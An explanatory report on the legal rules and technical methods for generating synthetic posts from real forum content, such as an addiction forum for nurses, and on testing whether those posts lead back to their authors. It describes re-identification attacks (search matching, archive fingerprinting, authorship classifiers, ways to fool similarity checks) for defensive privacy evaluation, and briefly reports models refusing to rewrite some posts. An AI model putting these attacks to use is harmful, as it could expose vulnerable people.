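The GDPR prohibits the use of data about health, political opinions, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and certain other special categories unless an exemption in Article 9 applies. The prohibition covers facts that someone could deduce from a post as well as those the writer states. For example, even a complaint about a broken coffee machine reveals something about the writer's health if it appears on a forum for nurses with addictions. Posts about an election reveal political opinions, so a dataset like the one on the American midterms raises the same issue.

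The exemption for facts that a person has "manifestly made public" seems to fit public posts best, but its threshold is high. Under a 2023 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, the controller must establish that the person intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the information accessible to the general public. For social media, the EDPB's draft guidance tells researchers to check the platform's settings and make sure that each user made an active choice. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch interprets the draft to mean that the exemption is more likely to cover influencers and bloggers than people whom others post about.

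The forum team should not rely on this exemption for the forum as a whole. The argument that every member chose to write on a page anyone can read would be fairly persuasive if the forum offered private and public areas and told members which was which. But if all posts were public by default, members made no such choice, and someone who uses a nickname to address other nurses in recovery may not have meant to address the general public. Even with such a choice, the exemption could not cover a post in which one nurse describes a colleague's relapse, because the colleague did not publish it.

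Speaking publicly about a subject does not make a person's other data on it available for use. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that Meta was not entitled to use other data about the sexual orientation of Max Schrems, a privacy campaigner, merely because he had mentioned it at a public event. By the same reasoning, a nurse who tells a newspaper about her recovery has not made her forum posts about it available for use.

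The alternatives are explicit consent and national law. Finland's Data Protection Act lifts the prohibition for scientific research with suitable safeguards, so the Finnish team has a much better option than arguing that its subjects intended their posts to be public. Other countries set different conditions, so a team with partners in several countries has to check the law in each.

In its draft on scraping, the EDPB suggests some leniency for companies that collect sensitive data by accident, based on a 2019 ruling about Google's search engine. The leniency would apply only if the company's activity resembles a search engine's in relevant ways, and if the company tries to filter out sensitive data and deletes any it still collects. It would not cover a project that chooses a forum because it is about addiction, since that project collects health data deliberately.

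Using special-category data on a large scale also requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and the measures that reduce them. The GDPR sets no number for "large scale", but with 4,000 people and such a sensitive subject, the team would be unwise to skip the assessment.

### Telling people who never heard from the researchers

A controller that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must normally inform that person within a month. The notice must state who the controller is, what data it holds and why, the legal basis, the source, the recipients and the person's rights. The controller is exempt from giving notice if doing so would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research.

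The forum case falls between two examples given by the EDPB. In the first, a developer collects a huge volume of posts going back 20 years, without names, from thousands or millions of people, and does not have to contact them individually. In the second, the developer collects two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 people whose full names and email addresses it has, and must write to each of them. Inside Privacy reports that, under the research draft, outdated contact details or data more than ten years old can also make individual notice disproportionate.

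The forum resembles the closed group in its size and recent posts, but its members use nicknames and the team has no email addresses. If the forum has a messaging system, a regulator could well expect the team to notify members through it. But an unexpected message from researchers might frighten people who thought nobody outside the group was reading. The team could ask the moderators to announce the project several weeks before collection starts and let members opt out, which would also show what members expect. If the team concludes that individual notice is disproportionate, it must still make the information public.

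As good practice for that public notice, the EDPB's draft recommends a searchable list of the web pages a developer has scraped. For a support forum, such a list would lead readers of the synthetic dataset to the people it is meant to protect. The draft recommends the list only "where possible", and naming the forum without listing individual threads seems a defensible compromise.

The notice should also name the company that runs the language model, or at least describe that kind of recipient. The Court of Justice held in 2025 that a controller must tell people who will receive their data even if the recipient cannot identify anyone from it. The people in that case had supplied the data directly, but the reasoning probably also applies to scraped posts.

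### Collecting less and keeping it for less time

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation allows a controller to use only the personal data it needs. For the forum team, this means deciding beforehand which threads and dates are relevant and leaving out profile pages, photographs and usernames. Automatic filters can catch telephone numbers and email addresses because these follow a fixed format. They will miss identifying details such as "the harbour clinic", so someone has to read at least a sample and replace such details before the posts go into a prompt. The EDPB expects researchers to use anonymised data, or failing that pseudonymised data (in which codes replace names), whenever that would serve the purpose. It allows directly identifying data only where strictly necessary.

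Replacing usernames with codes limits the damage if a file leaks or a model repeats part of its prompt, but it does not make a post anonymous, because the post's wording is still searchable.

Researchers may keep source posts after the project ends so that others can check the results, but they may not store them for unspecified future research. *Scientific Research and the GDPR* (2026), the law firm Sidley's summary of the draft, warns that open-ended repositories are likely to attract scrutiny. The forum team could keep the originals in encrypted storage for a fixed period that covers peer review and the first months after release. While the team holds the originals, the synthetic posts may still be personal data for the team, even if they are anonymous for everyone else.

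### Erasure requests, objections and deleted posts

People can ask a controller to erase their data. Researchers may refuse only if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it and proper safeguards are in place. The forum team could hardly claim such harm to its research if one member out of 4,000 asked it to remove a few posts before generation began. It would have a better case if the request came after publication and removing the posts would prevent anyone from verifying the results.

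People can also object to the use of their data when the legal basis is public interest or legitimate interest. Under the research draft, a controller may reject the objection if the processing is necessary for a task carried out for reasons of public interest. According to the EDPB, those reasons can include a private body's legitimate interest that coincides with the public interest. Sidley stresses that the processing must be strictly necessary, not just useful. National law can restrict these rights further. In Finland, a team that wants to restrict them for special-category data generally has to send its impact assessment to the regulator 30 days before starting.

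A team that has removed the usernames may not know whose posts it holds. The GDPR does not oblige it to identify people just to handle requests, but if a member supplies enough information to find their posts, such as the text and date, the team has to act. Finding the synthetic posts that drew on them is harder, so the team should record which source posts went into each prompt. It can then discard every synthetic post from the affected prompts and generate replacements. The record is also personal data and needs the same protection as the original posts.

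Fine-tuning makes this much harder because the posts influence the whole model. The EDPB acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the board for admitting this but complains that its requirements do not always reflect it. The difficulty of deletion is a reason to prefer prompting for a sensitive forum, or to settle opt-outs before any training.

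The GDPR has no general rule requiring researchers to delete their copy of a post when the user deletes the original, although platform terms may require it. But a deletion makes it harder to argue that the user expects further use of the post, or still wants a sensitive fact to be public. For a forum of this size, it takes little work to check which posts are still online shortly before generating the synthetic data, and to drop the rest.

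### Sending the posts to a model provider

If the team pastes forum posts into a commercial model, it passes health data to another company. That company is a processor if it handles the posts only on the university's instructions, and the GDPR then requires a contract covering those instructions, security, confidentiality and deletion. The contract is still required after usernames are removed if the university can identify the members, because the European Data Protection Board assesses a processor's data from the controller's point of view and would treat the posts the provider holds as personal data.

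Free consumer services are especially risky. If the company uses prompts to improve its own models, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis and Article 9 exemption. The university would also have disclosed people's addictions to a company for purposes unrelated to the study. The team should use a business service whose contract prohibits the provider from using prompts this way, and find out how long the provider keeps prompts and whether its staff or subcontractors can read them.

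Many providers are American, and the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area. A transfer is straightforward if the European Commission has found that the destination gives adequate protection, as it has for American companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Otherwise, the university and the provider usually sign standard Commission-approved clauses and check whether local law would undermine them. In April 2026, the EDPB also approved a certification scheme, Europrivacy, as a basis for transfers (EDPB, 2026). According to Inside Privacy, the EDPB treats a new international transfer as a change that requires an updated notice, so a university that switches to an American provider partway through must inform people again.

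Running an open-weight model on the university's own servers avoids the need for a processor contract and a data transfer. This is the better choice for posts this sensitive if the synthetic text is good enough.

### How British and American rules differ

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK's version of the GDPR. Stephenson Harwood's *The European Data Protection Board Releases New Guidelines* (2026) quotes the UK definition of scientific research as "any research that can reasonably be described as scientific". This definition covers commercial and privately funded work, and is wider than the EDPB's six factors. A company that generates synthetic posts for an internal study and never publishes the findings might meet the UK definition, but would have to do more to justify calling the study scientific research in the EU.

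Even under the wider definition, a British team using public posts needs a legal basis and has to inform people or justify not doing so. The ICO's *The research, archiving and statistics provisions* (2026), guidance the UK regulator updated on 18 November, also covers the safeguards that the new act requires. For health data, British law has an exemption for research in the public interest, but the exemption does not allow processing likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. Using posts from an addiction forum could fail that test if the synthetic posts led back to its members.

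Unlike the GDPR, American state privacy laws generally exclude publicly available information from their definition of personal data. In California and Virginia, the exclusion covers information that a business reasonably believes the person has lawfully made available to the general public. It can also cover what someone else has published about them, unless they had restricted the information to a specific audience. A company could therefore probably copy the open nurses' forum without breaching either state's privacy law, whereas the GDPR would require a legal basis and an Article 9 exemption for the same posts. The company would have a much weaker case for copying posts from a group that admits only approved members.

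Many American university teams are outside these laws. California's applies to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, and Virginia's exempts non-profit organisations and universities. Companies have to be more careful about what they add to the posts, because California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that an inference about a person can be personal information even if the business drew it entirely from public sources. If a company labelled each forum member with a predicted diagnosis before generating synthetic posts, those labels could therefore be regulated even though the original posts were not.

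These exemptions do not protect an American team from European law. The GDPR can apply to organisations outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people there, and tracking identifiable forum members' posts over three years could well count as monitoring.

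## Ways of generating the posts and what each carries over from real users

A team that is legally allowed to use the source posts still has to decide how much of them to show the model. *Evaluating Synthetic Data Generation from User Generated Text* (Chim, Ive and Liakata, 2025) judges synthetic posts by how well they preserve the meaning and style of the originals, and by how much they differ from the originals, a rough proxy for privacy. These aims conflict because the hesitations and odd phrasing that someone needs to study the language of people with a psychiatric condition also make a writer recognisable.

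Suppose a user posts on a forum about money problems: "only farrier in Brackwater, divorced since april, two months behind on rent lol". A farrier shoes horses, and Brackwater is an invented town. The job and the town together point to one person. The methods below are ordered by how much of this post they carry over, from most to least, although a fine-tuned model can be an exception if it memorises a whole post.

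### Rewriting each post

The simplest method gives the model one post at a time and asks for a new version. The farrier's post might become, "Being the sole farrier in Brackwater doesn't cover my rent, and since the divorce in April I owe two months." This changes the wording but keeps every fact. The closeness is also useful because each synthetic post corresponds to a real one, so if an expert has labelled the original as showing distress, the label probably still fits.

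Most teams would remove names first. Software looks for people, places, telephone numbers and similar identifiers, then masks them or replaces them with invented ones, so that Brackwater becomes Millford. Invented identifiers read better than blanks, but they have to be consistent, or a user's posts will contradict each other. A team can also change attributes, such as turning the farrier into a roofer. This hides the person better, but researchers studying rural trades would then draw false conclusions from the data.

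Automatic anonymisation misses a lot. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, asked GPT-4 to infer facts about the writers of comments before and after running the comments through a commercial anonymiser from Microsoft's Azure service. GPT-4 correctly identified the location of 80% of the writers before anonymisation and about half afterwards, even though the software was supposed to remove locations. The writers were invented, but an earlier study of real Reddit users had found the same weakness.

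### Why removing names is not enough

Removing the town's name from the farrier's post leaves the lower-case typing and the "lol", which help identify the author by writing style. It also leaves a dated life event and an unusual combination of facts.

*Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) measures such combinations by k, the number of people who match everything a text discloses. It calculates k as n × p, where n is the population size and p is the probability that a member of that population has all the disclosed attributes. Suppose the country has 6,000 farriers, and 2,000 of them are the only one in their town. If one in 100 of those 2,000 divorced in April, 20 remain. If a quarter of the 20 are behind on rent, k is 5.

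The last fraction has to be the rate among recently divorced farriers, because divorce makes money trouble more likely. Using the general population's rate of one in ten would give a k of 2. Zheng and colleagues found that language models often make this mistake, for example by treating autism and social anxiety as unrelated. Their method estimates each attribute given the others it depends on, and came within a factor of five of the human answer for 73% of texts.

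Zheng and colleagues consider an adversary who already knows the person's circumstances, such as a friend. A customer who knows about the farrier's divorce would need only this one post to learn about the debt. A k of 5 does not mean that any stranger could find the farrier, since no public list records who is behind on rent.

### Summarising before rewriting

A model can also summarise each post and write a new post from the summary. Ma and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, tried this on about 11,000 Reddit posts about financial hardship. Software first masks identifiers that follow a fixed format. A model then writes several summaries that keep the original sentiment, and the procedure picks one, favouring those closest in meaning to the original. A language model expands the chosen summary into a new post and then writes a variation of that post. Finally, filters discard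 the synthetic posts that most resemble the sources and those that a test model predicts unusually easily.

The summary might describe the farrier as a self-employed rural tradesperson who cannot pay the rent after a divorce, but nothing guarantees this. The mask will miss "Brackwater", and a summary that keeps "farrier" will score as closer to the original than one that drops it.

Ma and Rajtmajer compared their method with direct rewriting and with a general request for passages in the tone of someone struggling with poverty. The general request shows the model no real posts, but the procedure then keeps the texts most similar to them. These are the results with Phi-4, an open-weight model from Microsoft, without any formal privacy guarantee:

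| Method | Next words predicted correctly | Share of distinct word pairs | Membership attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rewriting | 37.0% | 0.48 | 78.4 |
| Summary, then new post | 33.2% | 0.68 | 54.1 |
| General request | 29.4% | 0.32 | 74.9 |

The prediction figures indicate how much a small model trained on the synthetic posts learned about the way real users write. A membership attack that guesses at random scores 50. Summarising therefore made the posts somewhat less useful than direct rewriting did, but greatly reduced what this attack could detect.

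The high score for the general request is odd because the model was given no real posts. Real posts did influence which texts the procedure kept, which may explain the score, or the score may reflect something other than copying. The same method scored 48.4 with GPT-3.5, so a single attack score is weak evidence for or against copying. Ma and Rajtmajer tested synthetic posts only individually. They warn that a rare combination of attributes repeated across several posts could still let someone rebuild a person's profile.

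### Training a model to hide the author

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting*, used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to rewrite texts in a way that disguises people, which ordinary rewriting does not aim to do. For each text, the model receives a list of the names found in it, a note on whether the style is unusual, and an earlier text in a similar style. It then writes several versions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A version scores well if it keeps the meaning and approximate length, follows the required format and drops the original names. The score also rewards a more common style for unusual writers and variety among the rest.

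After this rewriting, a classifier trying to identify which of ten people wrote each Yelp restaurant review had an F1 score of 0.51 (F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1). Its score was 0.66 to 0.68 after rewriting with three rival tools, and 0.75 when the same Llama model rewrote the reviews without the special training. About 8% of the original names remained, compared with 17% to 82% for the rivals across three datasets. The reviews' sentiment was about as easy to recognise as after rewriting with the best rival tool.

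This is a real improvement, but random guessing among ten equally prolific authors would be right only about a tenth of the time, so much of the authors' style remained. Shi and colleagues tested only whether a classifier could identify the gender of a tweet's writer, not which person wrote it, and they list short texts among the things their scoring needs to handle better.

One of their examples also shows how rewriting can make a post less realistic. A reviewer describes a bar in Old Metairie, a neighbourhood near New Orleans, that looks like a suburban house among other houses, and recommends it to people who miss their wilder nights at another bar. The rewritten review moves it to "the Oakwood district" and omits the second bar's name. It still describes a house among other houses, so a local might well recognise the place. But it no longer reads like anything a reviewer would write,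 with phrases such as "a clean and private variant of a concealed residential gathering spot".

### Prompting with several real posts

If the prompt contains several people's posts, the model can blend them, as it did with the nurse's post. Combining the farrier's post with one by a waitress and one by a van driver might produce a vet who cannot make rent after a break-up. This replaces the rare job with a more common one and the divorce with something vaguer. Each synthetic post no longer matches a single original, so expert labels don't carry over automatically, although the prompt can ask for posts with a particular label.

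The typical failure is that the model copies its examples. When Tari and colleagues gave ChatGPT three real posts as examples in their 2024 experiments, it sometimes reproduced them. At a low temperature, which makes a model's word choices less random, it did so most of the time. Leaving out the examples avoids this problem, but ChatGPT then wrote posts that were nearly identical to each other. A team that uses this method should compare every output with the posts in the prompt that produced it, using the record it keeps for erasure requests.

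Zheng and colleagues used a more careful version to make 50 synthetic Reddit posts to share publicly, on subjects such as depression, abortion and domestic violence. They collected real posts from city, university and health forums and kept those that disclosed at least four personal attributes. They took combinations of attributes from these posts, such as age, gender and a mental health condition, and randomly changed the values to create new profiles. They then gave a Llama model one profile and three real posts, and it wrote a post to fit the profile.

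The farrier's post could influence the result in two ways. The profile might retain the combination "occupation, marital status, finances" with different values, which is fairly harmless. The original might also be one of the three examples, in which case the model could reuse the Brackwater story for its invented person. Zheng and colleagues therefore inspected every post by hand and removed details that belonged to a real person, community or website. They also searched online for the invented names to make sure that no real person turned up. A name search would not reveal that the story came from one of the examples, so a checker also needs to compare the post with those examples.

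Much of the remaining work went into making the posts realistic. The Llama model ended posts with two or three questions and a thank-you, repeated phrases such as "I'm tired of" dozens of times, and described one student as both a first-year and a third-year. A second model, trained to turn polished text back into Reddit style, added typing errors at about the rate found on the real forums. In-house annotators shown a mixture of real and synthetic posts classified the synthetic ones correctly only 52% of the time. Annotators then spent another 20 to 30 minutes editing each post. At that rate, editing 10,000 posts would take between 3,300 and 5,000 hours, so a large project could check only a sample this thoroughly.

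### Fine-tuning a model on the posts

Fine-tuning adjusts the model itself until its output resembles the collection. The model can then write new posts without any real ones in the prompt. The farrier's post would be one of thousands used in training, and most outputs would contain no trace of it. But if the farrier had complained about Brackwater in 30 posts, the model might learn the phrase and repeat it in full. Earlier research cited by Yukhymenko and colleagues found that models memorise more as they get larger and as a text recurs more often in training. Nobody can predict which output will contain the memorised phrase, so this failure is harder to catch than copying from a known prompt.

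Fine-tuning can greatly improve fidelity. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model three of a user's past replies on X, with the tweets they answered, and asked it to reply to a fourth tweet. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 such cases and tested it on users not in the training data. On a measure of how closely two sets of texts match in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, the original model scored 0.90 against real replies in English and 0.80 in German. The fine-tuned copies scored 0.96 and 0.97. The original model also sounded more positive than real users, much like the models in the six-platform study by Tari and colleagues.

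Before training, Münker and colleagues removed the most active users, so that nobody contributed more than 24 examples. They did this to make the model learn general writing habits, but it should also reduce memorisation of any one person. Their published dataset does not protect users, because it includes each user's real history and real reply beside the synthetic reply. That is reasonable for research on detecting machine-written text, which needs both real and synthetic text. A team that wants to protect its source users would have to withhold the real text, and would do better not to give the model one person's history at all.

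The gain in fidelity depends on the model. When Ma and Rajtmajer fine-tuned the much older GPT-2 on their Reddit posts without privacy noise, a test model trained on its output predicted 24.4% of next words correctly. Accuracy was 35.9% when GPT-2 instead expanded summaries of the posts.

### Giving the model only patterns

A team can also study the real posts, write down what they have in common and give the model only that. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built SopriBench this way in *What Your Posts Reveal*. It contains 50 synthetic users with 500 posts and 1,569 images, and is used to test how much an AI system can infer about someone from an account. The researchers collected 11,243 posts from 318 public accounts on Instagram and Rednote, a Chinese lifestyle platform. For each account, annotators recorded details such as the occasion for a post, the kind of personal information it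 revealed, and whether the clue was in the caption, a ticket or the background of a photograph.

Gemini 3.1 Pro received a selection of these entries and no real posts. It invented a person with 28 attributes, planned which of them to expose, and wrote ten ordinary posts containing the clues. One invented person is a legal specialist in Hong Kong whose photograph of a morning commute shows a university alumni folder sticking out of a bag. If the farrier had been among the 318 users, the only trace left might be an entry recording that a caption revealed an occupation, with no mention of the job, the town or the divorce.

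A pattern can still be too specific. The entry "only practitioner of a rare trade in a small town, newly divorced" would simply summarise the farrier's post. A team can prevent this by using only patterns that occur in many accounts. Invented details may also match a real person by accident, and some SopriBench posts mention real public places so that a system can look them up on a map. Seven annotators therefore checked the images and removed accidental identifiers.

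In SopriBench, 63.4% of the exposed attributes can be inferred only by combining several posts. Peng and colleagues designed the benchmark to include such cases, so the figure does not show how common they are on real platforms. But their best system inferred 71% of all the exposed attributes at least roughly, which suggests that rewritten posts may still expose users if each user's posts are kept together under a pseudonym. Releasing the posts without linking them by user makes such inferences harder, but rules out studies of how individuals change over time.

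The main drawback of general patterns is that researchers can find only what the annotators thought to record. If farriers on the real forum had started warning each other about a particular lender, a dataset built from general patterns would not show it. *Towards Realistic Synthetic User-Generated Content* reports that plain instructions also reproduce the structure of conversations poorly. It instead guides the model with compact outlines of discussion threads, called scaffolds. An outline drawn from a single real thread would carry over more than a general pattern, because it could preserve an unusual sequence of events.

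### Inventing the users

The remaining method uses no source posts. Yukhymenko and colleagues built SynthPAI, the dataset they used in the anonymiser test, by having GPT-4 write 300 profiles, each with eight attributes, such as age, birthplace and income, and a description of how the person would write. An AI agent then played each profile on a simulated version of Reddit. The agents chose discussions that suited their profiles and replied to one another, under instructions to hint at their backgrounds without stating them. The result was 7,823 comments in 103 threads. The researchers reviewed every comment and recorded which attributes a reader could infer from it.

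This dataset has no source posts, so the farrier of Brackwater cannot enter it through one. GPT-4 could still generate a farrier in a real small town who happens to match someone, or repeat something from its training data, so it is worth checking this dataset for real people too.

Readers can barely tell SynthPAI's synthetic comments from real ones. In a test with 40 people, participants did so with 51.9% accuracy, judging 79% of the synthetic comments and 83% of the real ones to be human. Yukhymenko and colleagues also had 18 language models infer the invented users' attributes, and the models ranked in the same order as on real Reddit data. Their accuracy was about 10% lower, partly because real people sometimes state their age, income and location in a single post, which the agents generating SynthPAI's comments were told not to do. SynthPAI can therefore replace real comments for comparing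 inference tools or testing defences against them.

Synthetic posts are no substitute for real ones in a study of what farriers worry about. Chim and colleagues cite research in which models playing assigned personas produced caricatures, and a dataset full of these could mislead a researcher more than a small dataset would. Wu and Khatua, in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, spent about a month trying to train models of user behaviour on synthetic responses. They found a clear gap between generated and real replies to Reddit posts, and eventually collected data from real users instead.

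## Testing whether a synthetic post leads back to its source or author

A team can test its synthetic posts by trying to trace them back to real people with the methods an outsider might use. Because the team knows which real posts went into each prompt, it can check whether those methods identify the right people. An outsider with a search engine can look for similar wording. One who holds many real posts can train a classifier to recognise how particular people write, and one with a capable language model can compare what two accounts reveal about their owners' lives. A dataset may pass the search test and still fail the classifier or language model test.

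### Searching for the original post

In *Protecting Vulnerable Voices*, Jangra, De and colleagues (2025) ran a search test on a dataset modelled on posts by active members of r/lgbt, a Reddit community with about 1.2 million members. They wanted to share examples of people disclosing personal details online so that others could train software to detect such disclosures. They collected posts and comments that 400 members had written across Reddit, sampled 3,264 of them, and found personal details in 1,183.

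Three small open-weight models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Zephyr, each rewrote these posts on the team's own computers. The team prompted them to replace details such as age, religion and employer with others that suited the context, but to keep the tone, slang and spelling mistakes. The Llama models refused to rewrite some posts even after three attempts, and the team discarded results that no longer disclosed anything personal, which left 2,938 synthetic posts.

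The team then searched Google for the text of each synthetic post, opened any Reddit pages among the top ten results, and measured how similar the posts and comments on those pages were to the synthetic post. It discarded every synthetic post with a METEOR similarity score above 0.5.

| Model | Posts before the filter | Posts after | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 971 | 954 | 17 |
| Llama 3 | 913 | 900 | 13 |
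| Zephyr | 1,054 | 1,034 | 20 |

Researchers devised METEOR, a score from 0 to 1, to compare machine translations with human ones. It matches words in the two texts that are identical, share a stem or are synonyms. The score rises with the share of words matched and falls when the matched words come in a different order. One example is the farrier's post, "only farrier in Brackwater, divorced since april, two months behind on rent lol". The rewrite "Being the sole farrier in Brackwater doesn't cover my rent, and since the divorce in April I owe two months" scores about 0.65 under METEOR's standard settings, so the filter would remove it if the search found the original.

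But a model could also write, "I'm the one person shoeing horses round Brackwater. My marriage ended in spring and the landlord's owed eight weeks." This scores only about 0.1, although anyone who knows the farrier would recognise the story.

The search is another weak point. The cut-off appears to apply only to pages that Google returned, so if Google missed the original, the filter could not compare the synthetic post with it. An attacker with an archive of the forum would not need Google and could compare each synthetic post with every post on r/lgbt, including some that users have since deleted. Jangra and colleagues collected their own source posts through one such archive, Pushshift.

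The team's other measurements suggest that the filter missed close copies. Jangra and colleagues also compared each synthetic post with its source, using a divergence score that is 0 when the wording is identical and approaches 1 when the two texts share no phrases. Zephyr's posts averaged 0.95 and Llama 3's 0.89, but Llama 2's averaged only 0.58. A filter that was good at catching close copies should have removed far more of Llama 2's posts than of the others', but it removed between 1.4% and 1.9% of each model's posts.

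The synthetic posts may also have kept much of the writers' style, as instructed in the prompt. They scored 0.96 to 0.98 against their sources on a measure that compares vectors of writing style, where 1 means identical. These figures are hard to interpret because the team did not report scores for posts by unrelated members, and some measures of this kind give almost any two posts a high score. Still, a search for similar wording does not protect against someone who compares styles.

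### An attacker with the whole archive

Chim and colleagues tested a kind of attacker that the Google search does not cover. Their framework uses the same divergence measure and checks it against actual attacks. For one attack, they used data from TalkLife, a peer-support platform for mental health. They took 500 timelines, each with about 36 consecutive posts by one user, and rewrote every post by several methods. They then tried to match each synthetic timeline to its author among 37,900 users, whose full histories totalled 8.7 million posts.

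The matching method was fairly crude. It broke each post into overlapping three-character sequences and reduced these to a short numerical fingerprint, which makes it quick to find posts that share many sequences. For each synthetic timeline, it selected the user whose real posts had the most near-duplicates.

| How the method rewrote the posts | Divergence | Users correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
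| Rule-based edits to disguise style | 0.22 | 99% |
| Translation into German and back | 0.51 | 97% |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.75 | 73% |
| Paraphrase that strips out style | 0.84 | 45% |
| Paraphrase with different sentence structure | 0.90 | 31% |
| Paraphrase by a Llama 2 model | 0.96 | 4–5% |

The rule-based edits did worst, even though they were designed to hide authors and had beaten rival methods in a competition. They swap some words and split some sentences, which leaves most character sequences intact. The table also shows that the attacker still identified almost a third of users at a divergence of 0.9, which might seem safe. Scores from different datasets are not strictly comparable, but the 0.58 for Llama 2's r/lgbt posts looks poor beside these.

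This was a severe test because the attacker had every user's complete history, including the source posts, and about 36 synthetic posts from each person. The same attack would have much less to work with if it had only one synthetic post. But the test detected only shared spelling, so an attacker who compares meaning could exceed the 4–5% for Llama paraphrases.

### How similarity checks can pass a dataset that leaks

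A synthetic dataset can have a good average privacy score and still contain a near-copy of someone's post. In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) demonstrated the same problem with tabular data, using checks that synthetic data companies rely on. These checks withhold some real records from the generator. The synthetic data passes if, by a summary figure such as the average distance, it is no closer to the records the generator used than the withheld records are.

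Ganev and De Cristofaro built a dataset containing every unusual record from the original, altered imperceptibly, and a huge number of copies of one harmless record. It passed every check because the harmless copies dominated the summary figures. A dataset that reproduced the held-back records also passed. The equivalent for text would be 10,000 bland posts about rent and a nearly word-for-word copy of the farrier's post. A team should therefore list the closest matches individually and have someone read them.

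Filtering out synthetic records that are too close to real ones can itself expose the real ones. When Ganev and De Cristofaro applied such a filter to a large number of synthetic points on a plane, it left a visible hole around each unusual real point, revealing its location. This is unlikely to happen with posts, because an attacker would need an enormous number of synthetic posts, and the method already failed on tables with more columns unless the attacker was looking for a particular record.

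Their most powerful attack recovered between 78% and 100% of the unusual records, but the attacker had to query both the generator and the similarity checks repeatedly. Attackers can't do this if a team publishes one fixed file and keeps its similarity scores private. Running a public service that generates more posts on request or shows visitors how close a text is to the originals would be unwise.

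Looking for the nearest real record can also understate the risk when a synthetic record blends several real ones. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) examined methods that start from one real record and combine it with similar ones. When one such method, Avatar, combined ten records, an attack that calculated the most likely starting record was right in a third to half of cases, clearly more often than an attack that picked the closest record. With 100 records, the first attack's success rate fell to between 1% and 4%. The tests used medical and housing tables, and nobody can calculate such probabilities as neatly for a language model's prompt. Still, if a team puts several posts into each prompt, a synthetic post may be traceable to one of them even if it is not especially close to any.

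### Guessing the author with a classifier

Tari and Iamnitchi tested an attacker who has never seen the source posts but knows how the candidate authors write. They used about 116,000 Instagram posts by 132 Dutch influencers, setting aside 1,216 as source posts and training a classifier on most of the rest to identify a post's author. The classifier, based on the 2019 language model RoBERTa, identified the right influencer for 81% of real posts it had not seen. A simpler method based on distinctive words reached 58%, and another based on features such as sentence length, punctuation and emojis reached 32%.

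They then gave the classifier synthetic posts from three models. In one prompt, they showed the model real posts and asked for new ones true to their content and style. In another, they asked it to rewrite the posts in the voice of one of ten twentieth-century writers, such as Ernest Hemingway or Virginia Woolf, while preserving their meaning. They expected this to make influencers harder to tell apart, because many would share the same voice.

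| Posts | Correct author | Hashtags per post | Emojis per post | Positive posts that stayed positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 81% | 2.89 | 0.94 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, from examples | 29.7% | 2.00 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, literary voice | 22.8% | 1.28 | 0.09 | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1, from examples | 21.4% | 1.38 | 1.19 | 77% |
| DeepSeek R1, literary voice | 16.5% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 47% |
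| GPT-4o, from examples | 21.0% | 1.41 | 1.08 | 90% |
| GPT-4o, literary voice | 22.2% | 0.85 | 0.42 | 87% |

Even the lowest of these figures is well above guesswork. Choosing among the 132 influencers at random would be right 0.76% of the time. Always naming the most prolific one, who wrote 6,018 of the 116,000 posts, would be right about 5% of the time if the sample had the same mix of authors. The classifier was right roughly three to six times as often as that. But it was wrong about at least 70% of the synthetic posts, and an attacker would not know which answers to believe without some measure of confidence, which the study does not report.

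The literary voices helped with Gemini and DeepSeek but not with GPT-4o. Tari and Iamnitchi suggest this is because posts written in the same voice ended up close together for nine of the ten writers with DeepSeek and eight with Gemini, but only five with GPT-4o. The apparent increase for GPT-4o is about 15 posts out of 1,216, so it is safer to conclude that the literary voices made no difference than that they made things worse.

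Where the voices did help, they made the posts less like the real ones. Gemini's posts lost most of their emojis, and more than half of the positive posts were no longer positive. DeepSeek's posts covered ten topics that the real posts did not, compared with two when it worked from examples. Such posts would be of little use to a researcher studying how influencers advertise. Tari and Iamnitchi conclude that higher fidelity comes with greater exposure, and the results for Gemini and DeepSeek are consistent with that. But higher fidelity does not always bring greater exposure. Working from examples, GPT-4o reproduced 14 of the real topics and DeepSeek only five, yet the classifier performed about equally well on both. It is therefore worth trying several models before accepting a loss of fidelity.

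These percentages do not apply directly to ordinary users. The true author was always one of the 132 candidates, whereas a real attacker may face millions of accounts and cannot be sure that the right one is among them. Influencers are also easier to identify than someone who posts occasionally about everyday matters, because they post a great deal and cultivate a recognisable brand, and the classifier could see the hashtags and accounts they mention.

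The attacker's task was also harder because the classifier had been trained only on real posts. An attacker who knew which model and prompt the team had used could generate synthetic versions of the candidates' other posts and train on those instead. An overall accuracy of 20% could mean that the classifier recognises each author occasionally or a few authors nearly always, so anyone repeating the test should report the results for each author separately.

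### When one person's posts stay together

An attacker who can link several synthetic posts to the same account has much more evidence about the source author. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites an earlier Reddit experiment in which an attacker's top eight candidates included the right author 2% of the time with one real comment and 93% of the time with 16.

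Their own method is designed to protect the whole account instead of each post. It writes new posts from summaries, as Ma and Rajtmajer did with posts about financial hardship, but it produces several versions of each post and discards the half closest in style to the original. From the rest, it picks a combination that makes two sets of posts from the same account look less like each other and more like other people's posts.

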